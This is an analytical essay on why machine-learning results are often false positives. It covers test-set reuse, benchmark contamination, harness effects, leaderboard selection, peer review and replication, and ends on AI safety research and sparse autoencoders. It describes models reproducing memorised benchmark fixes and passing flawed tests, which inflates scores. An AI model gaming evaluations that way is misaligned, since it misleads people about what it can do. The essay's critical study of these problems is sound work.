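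Newly written test items would expose overfitting and contamination but not poor validity, because the new items would measure the wrong thing too. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers, similarly distinguishes errors within one benchmark from the question of whether progress on it carries over to other problems.

### Reusing the same test items

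A model's score on a test set differs somewhat from its true accuracy. For one model and $n$ items, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $k$ models, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most $k$ times as large. Setting it to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

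With a test set of 10,000 items, the worst error in a measured score at 95% confidence is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million (own calculations). The error grows only with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ for $k$ models and $n$ items, so researchers can evaluate a very large number of models on one test set. But this holds only if they fix all the models before they see any scores.

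Researchers usually look at one score before deciding what to try next. Suppose they learn only whether each model passed some threshold. Each yes or no doubles the number of models they might end up with, so after $k$ answers the final model could be any of $2^k$. Replacing $k$ with $2^k$ in the formula turns the logarithm into a multiple of $k$, so the possible error grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 1,000 answers and 10,000 items, it is about 19 points (own calculation).

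Someone who knows none of the answers can fairly easily score above chance on a test by using the scores of earlier submissions. For example, they could submit 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, keep each sheet that scores above 50%, and reverse every answer on each sheet that scores below. If they then answered each question by majority vote of the 1,000 sheets, they would score about 60%, but they would still score 50% on new questions. The best of the original random sheets would score only about 51.6% (own calculations).

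In practice, researchers developing image classifiers mostly use scores to decide which methods to keep, which gives the test set much less influence. If only 20 of 1,000 attempts set a new record, and researchers react only to records, the largest possible error falls from 19 points to 7 (own calculation). The real error could be far smaller.

The evidence suggests that repeated testing on the same data has caused little overfitting. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two widely used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same. If years of reuse had produced the ranking, the leaders should have lost their lead. The same year, Roelofs and colleagues studied competitions on the website Kaggle, where organisers hold back part of the test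 data until the end, and also found little overfitting. Liao and colleagues list further benchmarks with the same result, including the reading test SQuAD and the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings. They find this surprising, and note that most of the studies covered classification.

This history is reassuring about comparisons between models, but less so about the scores themselves. Scores fell on the new images, although those images may simply have been harder.

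It is much less clear that this reassurance applies to language models, partly because many of their tests are short. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, the formula allows an error of 10 points on a 500-problem test and 42 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24 (own calculations; the formula is pessimistic for tests this small). Developers also learn more than a score from a test, because they can read the model's wrong answers and write training data to fix them.

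The bigger difference is in the training data. The formula assumes that earlier scores are the only information about the test items used in building the model. Leakage mattered even for the image classifiers of the 2010s, which learned from fixed training sets. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which removing duplicated images from CIFAR-100 lowered models' accuracy by as much as 14% in relative terms. A language model's training data may include the whole test, in which case neither version of the formula limits the error.

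### Test problems in the training data

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether language models can do a programmer's job. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a report of a real bug and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Both the code and the original fixes are public, so they are likely to be in any large model's training data.

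OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen an older, larger set of problems. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason. To test for it, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to draw out details that each model could know only from training. Another model rated how much each answer revealed, and in the strongest cases a separate judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

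All three models reproduced some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number, and reproduced even the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word.

This establishes that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI doesn't estimate what share they had seen or how many points it added to their scores. The closest thing to a measure is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this setting had probably been added in a later version of the software, and that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour.

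Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark (own calculation). The best published score had risen by 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't claim that the model memorized all 31, and some may have been lucky guesses or more solvable than they looked. But memorizing a few dozen problems would be enough to raise a score by as much as that six-month gain.

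### Scores that measure something else

The "edit_only" problem also has a bad test. A programmer who fixed the bug but didn't guess the name of the setting would fail. OpenAI's second reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that it contains many such problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it didn't mention.

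The 59.4% applies only to the problems o3 had struggled with, so it says nothing direct about the other 362. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those 82 were truly unsolvable and all the others were fine, an honest model could score at most about 84% (own calculations), and the best models were already at 81%. Near such a ceiling, a model that remembers the original fixes has an advantage over a better programmer that doesn't. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". (Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, and unlike OpenAI it doesn't sell models that compete on this one.)

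OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these problems, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents reviewed those 286, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers per problem, working separately from the agents, put the number at 249.

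A broken problem can be too hard or too easy, and SWE-bench Pro must have both kinds or something stranger. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved problems. If 249 are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers gave tests weak enough to pass an incomplete fix as the main fault in only about 69 cases, so at least 36 of the passes were on problems with a different main fault. With the agents' lower count of 200 broken problems, the same subtraction leaves at least 26 (own calculations).

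The audit can't show why the score is high. The models may have become good at guessing what a vague description leaves out, they may have memorized the original fixes, or the reviewers may have been too quick to call a problem broken. In the first case, the score reflects some real skill, though not quite the one the benchmark was supposed to measure.

A score can also depend heavily on the harness, the program that presents the test to the model and passes its answers back. In an older example of this effect, Liao and colleagues report that unstated settings in BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, could shift results by up to 1.8 points. The top two systems on one translation dataset were 0.14 points apart. The effect can be much larger for language models that act over many steps.

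ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score compares a player's efficiency with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two sets of scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long.

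| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model performed better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, and it cost less to run.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two of its staff explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Enabling two settings to change both behaviours raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the complaint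 is reasonable because customers use the model with those settings switched on.

Both harnesses give valid scores, but for different claims. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies' models, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement of 55 points over Sol. The mismatched comparison adds another 37 points that come from the change of harness rather than from Astra being a better model.

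A near-perfect score isn't peculiar to Astra either. The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level. So "Astra can nearly saturate this benchmark with the right harness" is well supported, while "Astra has an ability that other models lack" is not, at least on the evidence of the 99.9%. ARC Prize itself said that it was not claiming the model had reached human-level general intelligence. (Benchmarks that claim to measure safety also leave a gap between the score and the claim.)

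### Choosing which score the public sees

Chatbot Arena, run by an organisation called LMArena, has no fixed test set that could leak. Anyone can type in a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard then uses the votes to estimate a strength $\theta$ for each model, such that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

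The published score is a logarithm of this strength. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64% (own calculations).

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased models on the Arena under code names. Between January and March 2025, the researchers asked the anonymous models who had made them and collected 5,864 pairs of answers. They identified 27 unreleased models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 private variants then publicly released one model, which ranked second.

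Testing many variants and releasing the best raises the expected score, but Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much of the increase is false. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and found that the best of 20 scores about 50 points above the average. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which is inconsistent with that result. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

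The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about the variants. If all the variants are equally good, their scores differ only by luck. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and Singh and colleagues calculate that the luckiest of 50 identical models would score 17.7 points too high. Their formula is an approximation that gives too high a figure, and the exact expected value is about 14 points (own calculation), not far from LMArena's 11.

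In reality the variants differ, because developers train them differently. Singh and colleagues also calculate a gain of about 56 points for the best of 50 variants when the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Without the approximation, the gain is about 47 points. About 43 of those points are a real difference between the chosen variant and the average one, and only about 4 are luck (own calculations, assuming normal distributions). *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that criticises the simulation, also separates real differences from luck, and argues that helping a company to find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

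Picking the best of 50 variants seems to produce a mostly true result if the claim is that people on the Arena prefer this model. It can mislead if the claim is that Meta builds better models than a competitor. Suppose two companies are equally good at building models, but one submits the best of 50 variants and the other submits a typical one. The first will lead by 47 points, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 49 variants will wrongly conclude that it builds better models, even though its score is nearly accurate. Selection also favours whatever Arena voters like, which may have little to do with how useful the model is elsewhere.

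Singh and colleagues also tested selection on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, and the difference is indeed only about 1.1 standard errors. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors with nine models in between (own calculations). Two pairs of models are too few to show how large the effect usually is, but they show that selection among real variants can easily add a few dozen points, enough to move a model several places in the table.

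Developers can also collect requests from Arena users through each private variant and use them for training. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, keeping the total amount of training fixed. The model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The flat MMLU score is also weak evidence of overfitting, because learning to write answers that people like probably wouldn't teach a model more facts.

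Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena says any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release.

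New votes will remove the lucky part of the score, which is the smaller part by the calculation above, but they won't show how many variants the company tried or how the others did. Soon after the paper appeared, Willison objected on his weblog that a company that can quietly withdraw its weaker results has an incentive to game the ranking, and that the public loses useful information about how good the company is at building models. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of private variants one company can test at once, for example at three.

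## Why wrong results are published and seldom retested

A team whose new method does worse than the baseline usually drops it and tries something else, and other researchers never hear about the failure. If the method appears to do better, the team usually submits a paper to a large annual conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where volunteer reviewers have a few weeks to judge it. If the reviewers accept a false positive, other researchers may soon build on it, and few have much reason to retest it first.

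### The filter for positive and novel results

Conference guidelines ask reviewers to judge a paper's novelty, significance and soundness. These are hard to assess, and Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that reviewers often rely on better performance as a proxy. Conferences accept some papers showing that an existing method works worse than people thought. For example, a 1994 paper on why early recurrent networks were hard to train led to a better design. Conferences are much less likely to accept a paper whose new method fails to beat existing ones.

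Hiding negative results makes the published positive ones less reliable when several teams test the same idea. When each idea is tested only once, it has no such effect. In Colquhoun's example of 1,000 hypotheses, 45 of the 125 positive results are false whether or not anyone publishes the 875 negative ones. Now suppose ten teams independently test each idea, with the same base rate (10%), power (80%) and false-positive rate (5%). A false idea then has a 40% chance of producing at least one positive result, while a true idea is almost certain to produce one. If conferences publish only the first positive result, because negative results are unwelcome and further positive ones aren't novel, 78% of the published ideas are false (own calculation). If all ten teams published, readers could easily tell true ideas from false ones, since a true idea would succeed in about eight of the ten tests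 and a false one usually in one or none.

Data from psychology give a rough measure of the filter's strength. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Positive results appeared in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. If the filter were the only difference, psychologists would be publishing about 3% of their negative results (own calculation). The true figure is probably higher, because flexible analysis also turns some negative results into positive ones. Much of the filtering happens before peer review. Lee cites another study in which researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation.

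For machine learning, the closest evidence comes from McGreivy and Hakim's 2024 review, which Leech and colleagues cited on weak baselines. It covered 82 articles on solving the equations of fluid flow, and according to Lee's summary, 93% of them claimed that machine learning beat conventional numerical methods. Of those claims, 79% relied on a weak baseline, which leaves about 16 articles that claimed a win over a reasonable one (own calculation). McGreivy and Hakim concluded that negative results were missing because researchers almost never publish them, not because machine learning almost always wins.

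The 93% alone can't establish this, because a method compared with a weak baseline may really win nearly every time, leaving few losses to hide. But a team can also use a weak baseline to hide a loss, by leaving out a strong baseline that beat its method and reporting only the comparison with a weaker one.

### What conference reviewers catch

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees to measure how much decisions depend on who happens to review a paper.

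| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), which reports their 2021 experiment, found no sign that review had become noisier, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. The committees agreed least on the most prominent papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only three were on both lists. *The Review Lottery* (2026),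 which estimates review noise at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, simulated two committees with three reviewers each and found about as much disagreement as the 2021 experiment did.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), written by the chairs of the 2014 conference, traces much of the disagreement to personal opinion. It splits each score into a part shared by everyone who reviewed the paper, a part for how generous the reviewer generally is, and a remainder for that reviewer's own view of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

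Averaging three reviewers should cancel much of this. On these figures, two committees' average scores should correlate at about 0.75 (own calculation), but the measured correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence say that 0.55 fits their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's correlation between two single reviewers. The shortfall may arise because reviewers influence each other when they discuss a paper, so their errors don't cancel.

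These experiments measure whether committees agree, not whether they are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting each paper's references would agree perfectly. Much of the disagreement in 2021 was about how good a paper was, not whether its results were true. When the organisers later asked the senior reviewers about papers the committees had disagreed on, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline.

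In some cases, though, one committee found a faulty proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers for what they considered a fatal flaw, although one committee had accepted them. These were about 1% of the two committees' 401 acceptances. At that rate, about two dozen of the roughly 2,300 papers accepted that year would have a fatal flaw that a second committee could find (own calculations). The real number of wrong papers must be higher, since both committees can miss the same flaw. Reviewers also can't tell from a paper's text that its authors ran ten seeds and reported one.

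Cortes and Lawrence also compared review scores with later citations. They found a correlation for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but essentially none for the 414 accepted papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The lack of correlation among accepted papers is partly expected, because their scores are all fairly high and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation.

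### Building on results that nobody has checked

The number of papers is growing faster than the number of people qualified to check them. According to Lee, submissions to ICLR rose from roughly 7,000 for its 2024 conference to almost 20,000 for 2026. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely AI-generated.

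In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) collect cases in which later work relied on a mistake. One case concerns "best-of-n" sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a second model picks the best. A well-known OpenAI paper from 2020 gave a formula for how far this moves the model's answers from its usual ones. Several later studies used the formula to examine what happens when a model is optimised too hard against an imperfect reward, but the formula actually gives only a loose upper limit. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether the correct values would change those studies' results.

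Another case is Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers. Nearly 14,000 papers have cited the paper that introduced it. One of that paper's two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers can learn this only by piecing together comments from across the internet.

One round of retesting would remove most false positives that arise by chance. If other teams retested all 125 positive results in Colquhoun's example, with the same power and false-positive rate, about 64 true results and 2 false ones would pass. The share of false results would fall from 36% to about 3% (own calculation). This assumes that the retests don't repeat a mistake from the original study, such as using the same badly tuned baseline.

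But retesting brings researchers little credit. Karl and colleagues note that someone who reimplements old methods could use the time to propose a new one, which is much more likely to be published. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new optimizer had beaten a badly tuned baseline and reported it only on Twitter, saying that the research community would not value a paper about it. Published critiques may also attract little attention. One response to a famous paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) has 2% as many citations as the original.

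There is often no official way to correct the original paper either. A journal has editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction. Conferences generally have no such editors after the event, and according to Schaeffer and colleagues they can't make authors withdraw a paper. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them. (Many of these cases are anecdotes, some about disputes in which Schaeffer and colleagues took part, and they acknowledge that there are probably two sides to each.)

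### Rerunning code is not retesting the claim

Many conferences encourage authors to share their code, which makes results much easier to reproduce. But if the code contains a badly tuned baseline or leaked test data, anyone who reruns it will get the same false result.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (AAAI 2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 papers required data or hardware that the team couldn't get. The team spent up to 40 working hours on each of the other 22, without contacting the original authors.

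| Available material | Attempted | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, the team succeeded with 86% of the papers that shared code and data and 33% of those that shared only data. The difference is large but not quite significant at the 5% level, because there were so few papers (p = 0.06 on Fisher's exact test, own calculation). "Success" is also a generous label, since it means only that every experiment the team completed agreed with the paper. For one of the successes, the team completed one experiment out of ten. It completed all the experiments for only three of the 22 papers.

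The two rows also involve different kinds of test. When the team had both code and data, it mostly reran the original code. When it had only data, it had to write new code from the paper's description, which is closer to replication. Success with new code is better evidence for the claim, because the new code is less likely to contain the original's mistakes. If the team fails to reproduce a result this way, the claim may be false, but the paper may also have left out a detail, or the team may have made an error or run out of time. Doc2Vec was among the papers for which the team got no result within 40 hours.

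To find what predicted success, Gundersen and colleagues also recorded 20 types of problem and fitted a statistical model that used them to classify each paper as a success or failure. Poor documentation of data seemed to matter most. The attempt failed in all five cases where the dataset found online didn't match the one described in the paper. Poorly documented code didn't seem to matter, as long as the authors had shared it.

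This part of the study is weak. The model sorted 91% of the papers correctly, but with 20 predictors, 22 papers and no separate test set, it could probably have sorted random labels quite well too. Its results also suggest that failing to specify random seeds is a good sign, since all four papers with that problem were successes. This is probably because the team could notice missing seeds only when it had the code, and papers with code usually succeeded.

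Other estimates vary widely. Gundersen and colleagues cite three studies that could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of their selected papers by running the shared materials. They also cite Raff, who in 2019 reimplemented 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. That sample leaned towards methods he knew well.

Shared code is more useful when someone changes the experiment than when they rerun it unchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote a sample refutation of a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025. They ran additional experiments with the paper's code and concluded that the evidence did not support its central claim.

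Much published work can't be checked even in the simpler way. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Only 19 papers linked to their code. Two thirds linked to their data, but about a third of the papers with links had at least one broken link.

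The audit found 427 problems, and only one paper had none. Some problems, such as a paywall, don't make a result less likely to be true, but others do. In 24 papers, the researchers apparently didn't test their model on held-out data, and in seven more the auditors couldn't tell. Of the 46 papers that used significance tests, 18 used several without correcting for the number of tests. The median number of tests was 24, which gives a 71% chance of at least one false positive if every hypothesis is false and the tests are independent (own calculation).

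Destefanis and colleagues found no improvement over the five years. Two of the papers contained phrases such as "novel insects" where the authors presumably meant "new bugs", a typical sign of text disguised to get past plagiarism software. Both papers had passed peer review, and other researchers had cited them. The sample covers one specialised field and 74 journals and conferences, so it can't show how common such problems are at NeurIPS.

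### Publishing negative results and refutations

Karl and colleagues want conferences to accept more papers about methods that didn't work, so that other teams don't waste time and computing power on the same ideas. One objection is that a failure means little, because the method might have worked with better settings or without a bug in the code. Karl and colleagues reply that a positive result can equally depend on lucky settings or a convenient choice of datasets.

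When most ideas are false, a negative result is usually right. In Colquhoun's example, 855 of the 875 negative results are correct, or about 98%. Even with a power of only 20%, about 91% would be correct (own calculations). But a negative result often isn't very informative, since anyone who knew the base rate would already have been 90% sure that the idea was false. Karl and colleagues accept something like this when they say that a new method's failure is worth a paper only if it is surprising or comes with a good analysis of why it happened.

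Publishing more failures also takes up readers' time. Lee argues that leaving them unpublished made sense when finding a record of someone's failure took longer than repeating the experiment, but that language models can now search such records quickly. Lee offers no experiment to support this, and warns that many careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a narrower change, a conference track for papers that correct influential earlier work. They argue that critiques need their own track because main-track reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised paper and occasionally have ties to its authors. Conferences would link each accepted refutation to the paper it criticises and give the original authors a role in the review.

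Schaeffer and colleagues consider several objections to a special track for refutations. Good critiques can already get into the main conference, and one on deep reinforcement learning won an award. A special track might also attract petty or hostile submissions. Refutations can themselves be wrong, and they give an example in which critics found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. This risk is considerable if the refutation is only a failed retest. In the round of retesting above, about 59 results would fail, and 16 of them (27%) would be true (own calculation).

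A track that published only refutations would also filter results by their outcome. If ten teams retested a true result with 80% power, the chance that at least one team failed to reproduce it would be 89% (own calculation). The literature would then contain any failed retests but none of the successful ones.

Reviewer time is a problem for both proposals. Schaeffer and colleagues say there are too few qualified reviewers, which is one reason they don't expect much from reforming ordinary review, but a new track would need reviewers too. If refutations added 1% to the 27,000 submissions they report for NeurIPS 2025, there would be 270 more papers to review (own calculation). This seems manageable, although each would take longer to review because the reviewer has to understand two papers and probably a reply.

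By late 2026, NeurIPS had adopted parts of these ideas. NeurIPS (2026) asked authors in its main track to choose a type of contribution, and one option was "Negative Results", for papers that mainly contribute an understanding of a negative result. It set a high bar for the significance and originality of these papers. A separate NeurIPS call invited work on reproducibility, including replications of published claims and "rigorous confirmation of prior results". By including confirmations, the call avoided filtering out successful replications, which a track for refutations alone would do. The smaller Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) also continued in 2026, and its call covered test contamination and invalid comparisons between models.

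### Whether reuse corrects the record

One could argue that machine learning hardly needs safeguards against false positives, because people use its methods. They adopt the methods that work and drop the rest, whatever the original papers claimed. On this view, a false positive wastes some readers' time but does little lasting harm.

Many papers claimed to have found an optimizer up to twice as fast as AdamW, but AdamW remained the standard choice for language models. So most of the exaggerated claims did not change which optimizer people used.

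But reuse is a good test only of failures that users can see. People quickly remove a new component that makes training crash, but if a component does nothing, the model still trains and scores reasonably, and nobody finds out unless they train another model without it. A real gain of a few per cent is equally hard to notice, so users may ignore a method that works along with several that don't. Even visible failures can take years to lead to a correction. The award-winning 2021 critique of deep reinforcement learning examined more than 16 prominent publications up to six years old, many of which had claimed improvements that did not hold up.

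Researchers seem to cite sounder papers only slightly more often than flawed ones. In the sample of Destefanis and colleagues, the correlation between a paper's number of problems and its citations per year was -0.21. This is weak evidence about reuse, because researchers can cite a paper without using its method.

A method can be useful even if a result reported for it is false. Thousands of people may find Doc2Vec useful for their documents without testing the accuracy reported in 2014, so their experience is evidence that the method is useful but not that it reached that accuracy.

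Reuse is even less likely to expose false explanations. A paper in *Nature* and two prominent NeurIPS papers claimed that networks trained to keep track of their own position naturally develop activity patterns like those in the brains of mammals. Schaeffer and other colleagues later argued that the patterns came from the researchers' subtle design choices, not from the task. If the critics are right, the original claim about the brain is false, but the networks keep track of their position just as well. Someone who reused them for that purpose would have no reason to doubt the claim.

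## False positives in AI safety research

AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to notice or prevent it. Many of its claims are about what goes on inside a model, or what a model would do in a situation that hasn't come up yet. Ordinary use of a model rarely exposes mistakes in these claims.

Safety researchers can make the same errors as other machine learning researchers, but some conditions in their field make false positives more likely or harder to correct. Studying a model's internals requires its weights, so much of this work covers a few small public models. Researchers have no agreed measure of properties such as honesty. One alarming transcript can get more attention than a table of averages. Researchers often publish on blogs before or instead of peer review. Companies also replace their models within months, so a retest may come too late to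 matter for that model.

### Meaningful features in random networks

As a language model reads, each layer turns each word into a list of a few thousand numbers. These are hard to interpret, because a single number usually plays a part in several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the list $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ from a much larger dictionary:

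$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

For any one word, almost all the $z_j$ are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope it stands for a concept the model uses, such as "legal terms". If a feature stood for deception, people could monitor that feature. But training only rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing $\mathbf{x}$ accurately from few features, and the model may not use those features at all.

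To check whether features are meaningful, researchers often compute an automatic interpretability score. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and describes what they have in common. Then a language model uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Accurate predictions count as evidence that the feature is meaningful.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights check from the "dead salmon" experiment to this score, using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In many settings, the randomized models scored close to the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. When they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, the scores fell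 almost to chance. So the scoring method does detect a lack of structure, but, as with BERT, some of the structure it detects probably comes from the text itself.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that was not reflected in the scores. In a random network, a feature tended to respond to one word or a handful of words. In the later layers of a trained network, features responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues argue only that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something extra in trained models. They don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing extra.

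In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The features in this version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

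This result is less damning than it sounds. A direction that has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point. In this model, which uses 2,304 numbers per word, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 (own calculations). The "nearly random" features could therefore learn a great deal. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 85% for a normal one, and was clearly worse at editing the model's factual answers. It did equally well only in a test that used single features to classify texts.

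Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they knew the right answer. They built the data from 3,200 known features, all equally common, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. Three types explained about 67% of the variation, which would normally seem good, but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three found only 3. The fourth type found 99.9% of the features, so autoencoders can recover them, but explaining much of the variation doesn't show that they have. Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are a critique of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

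### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

A sparse autoencoder might be useful even if its features don't quite match the model's own concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines from a model's internal activity. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then picked again with probes built on autoencoder features added to the list. Adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score under normal conditions and didn't help when training data were scarce or unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, the autoencoder probes did no better than an ordinary classifier.

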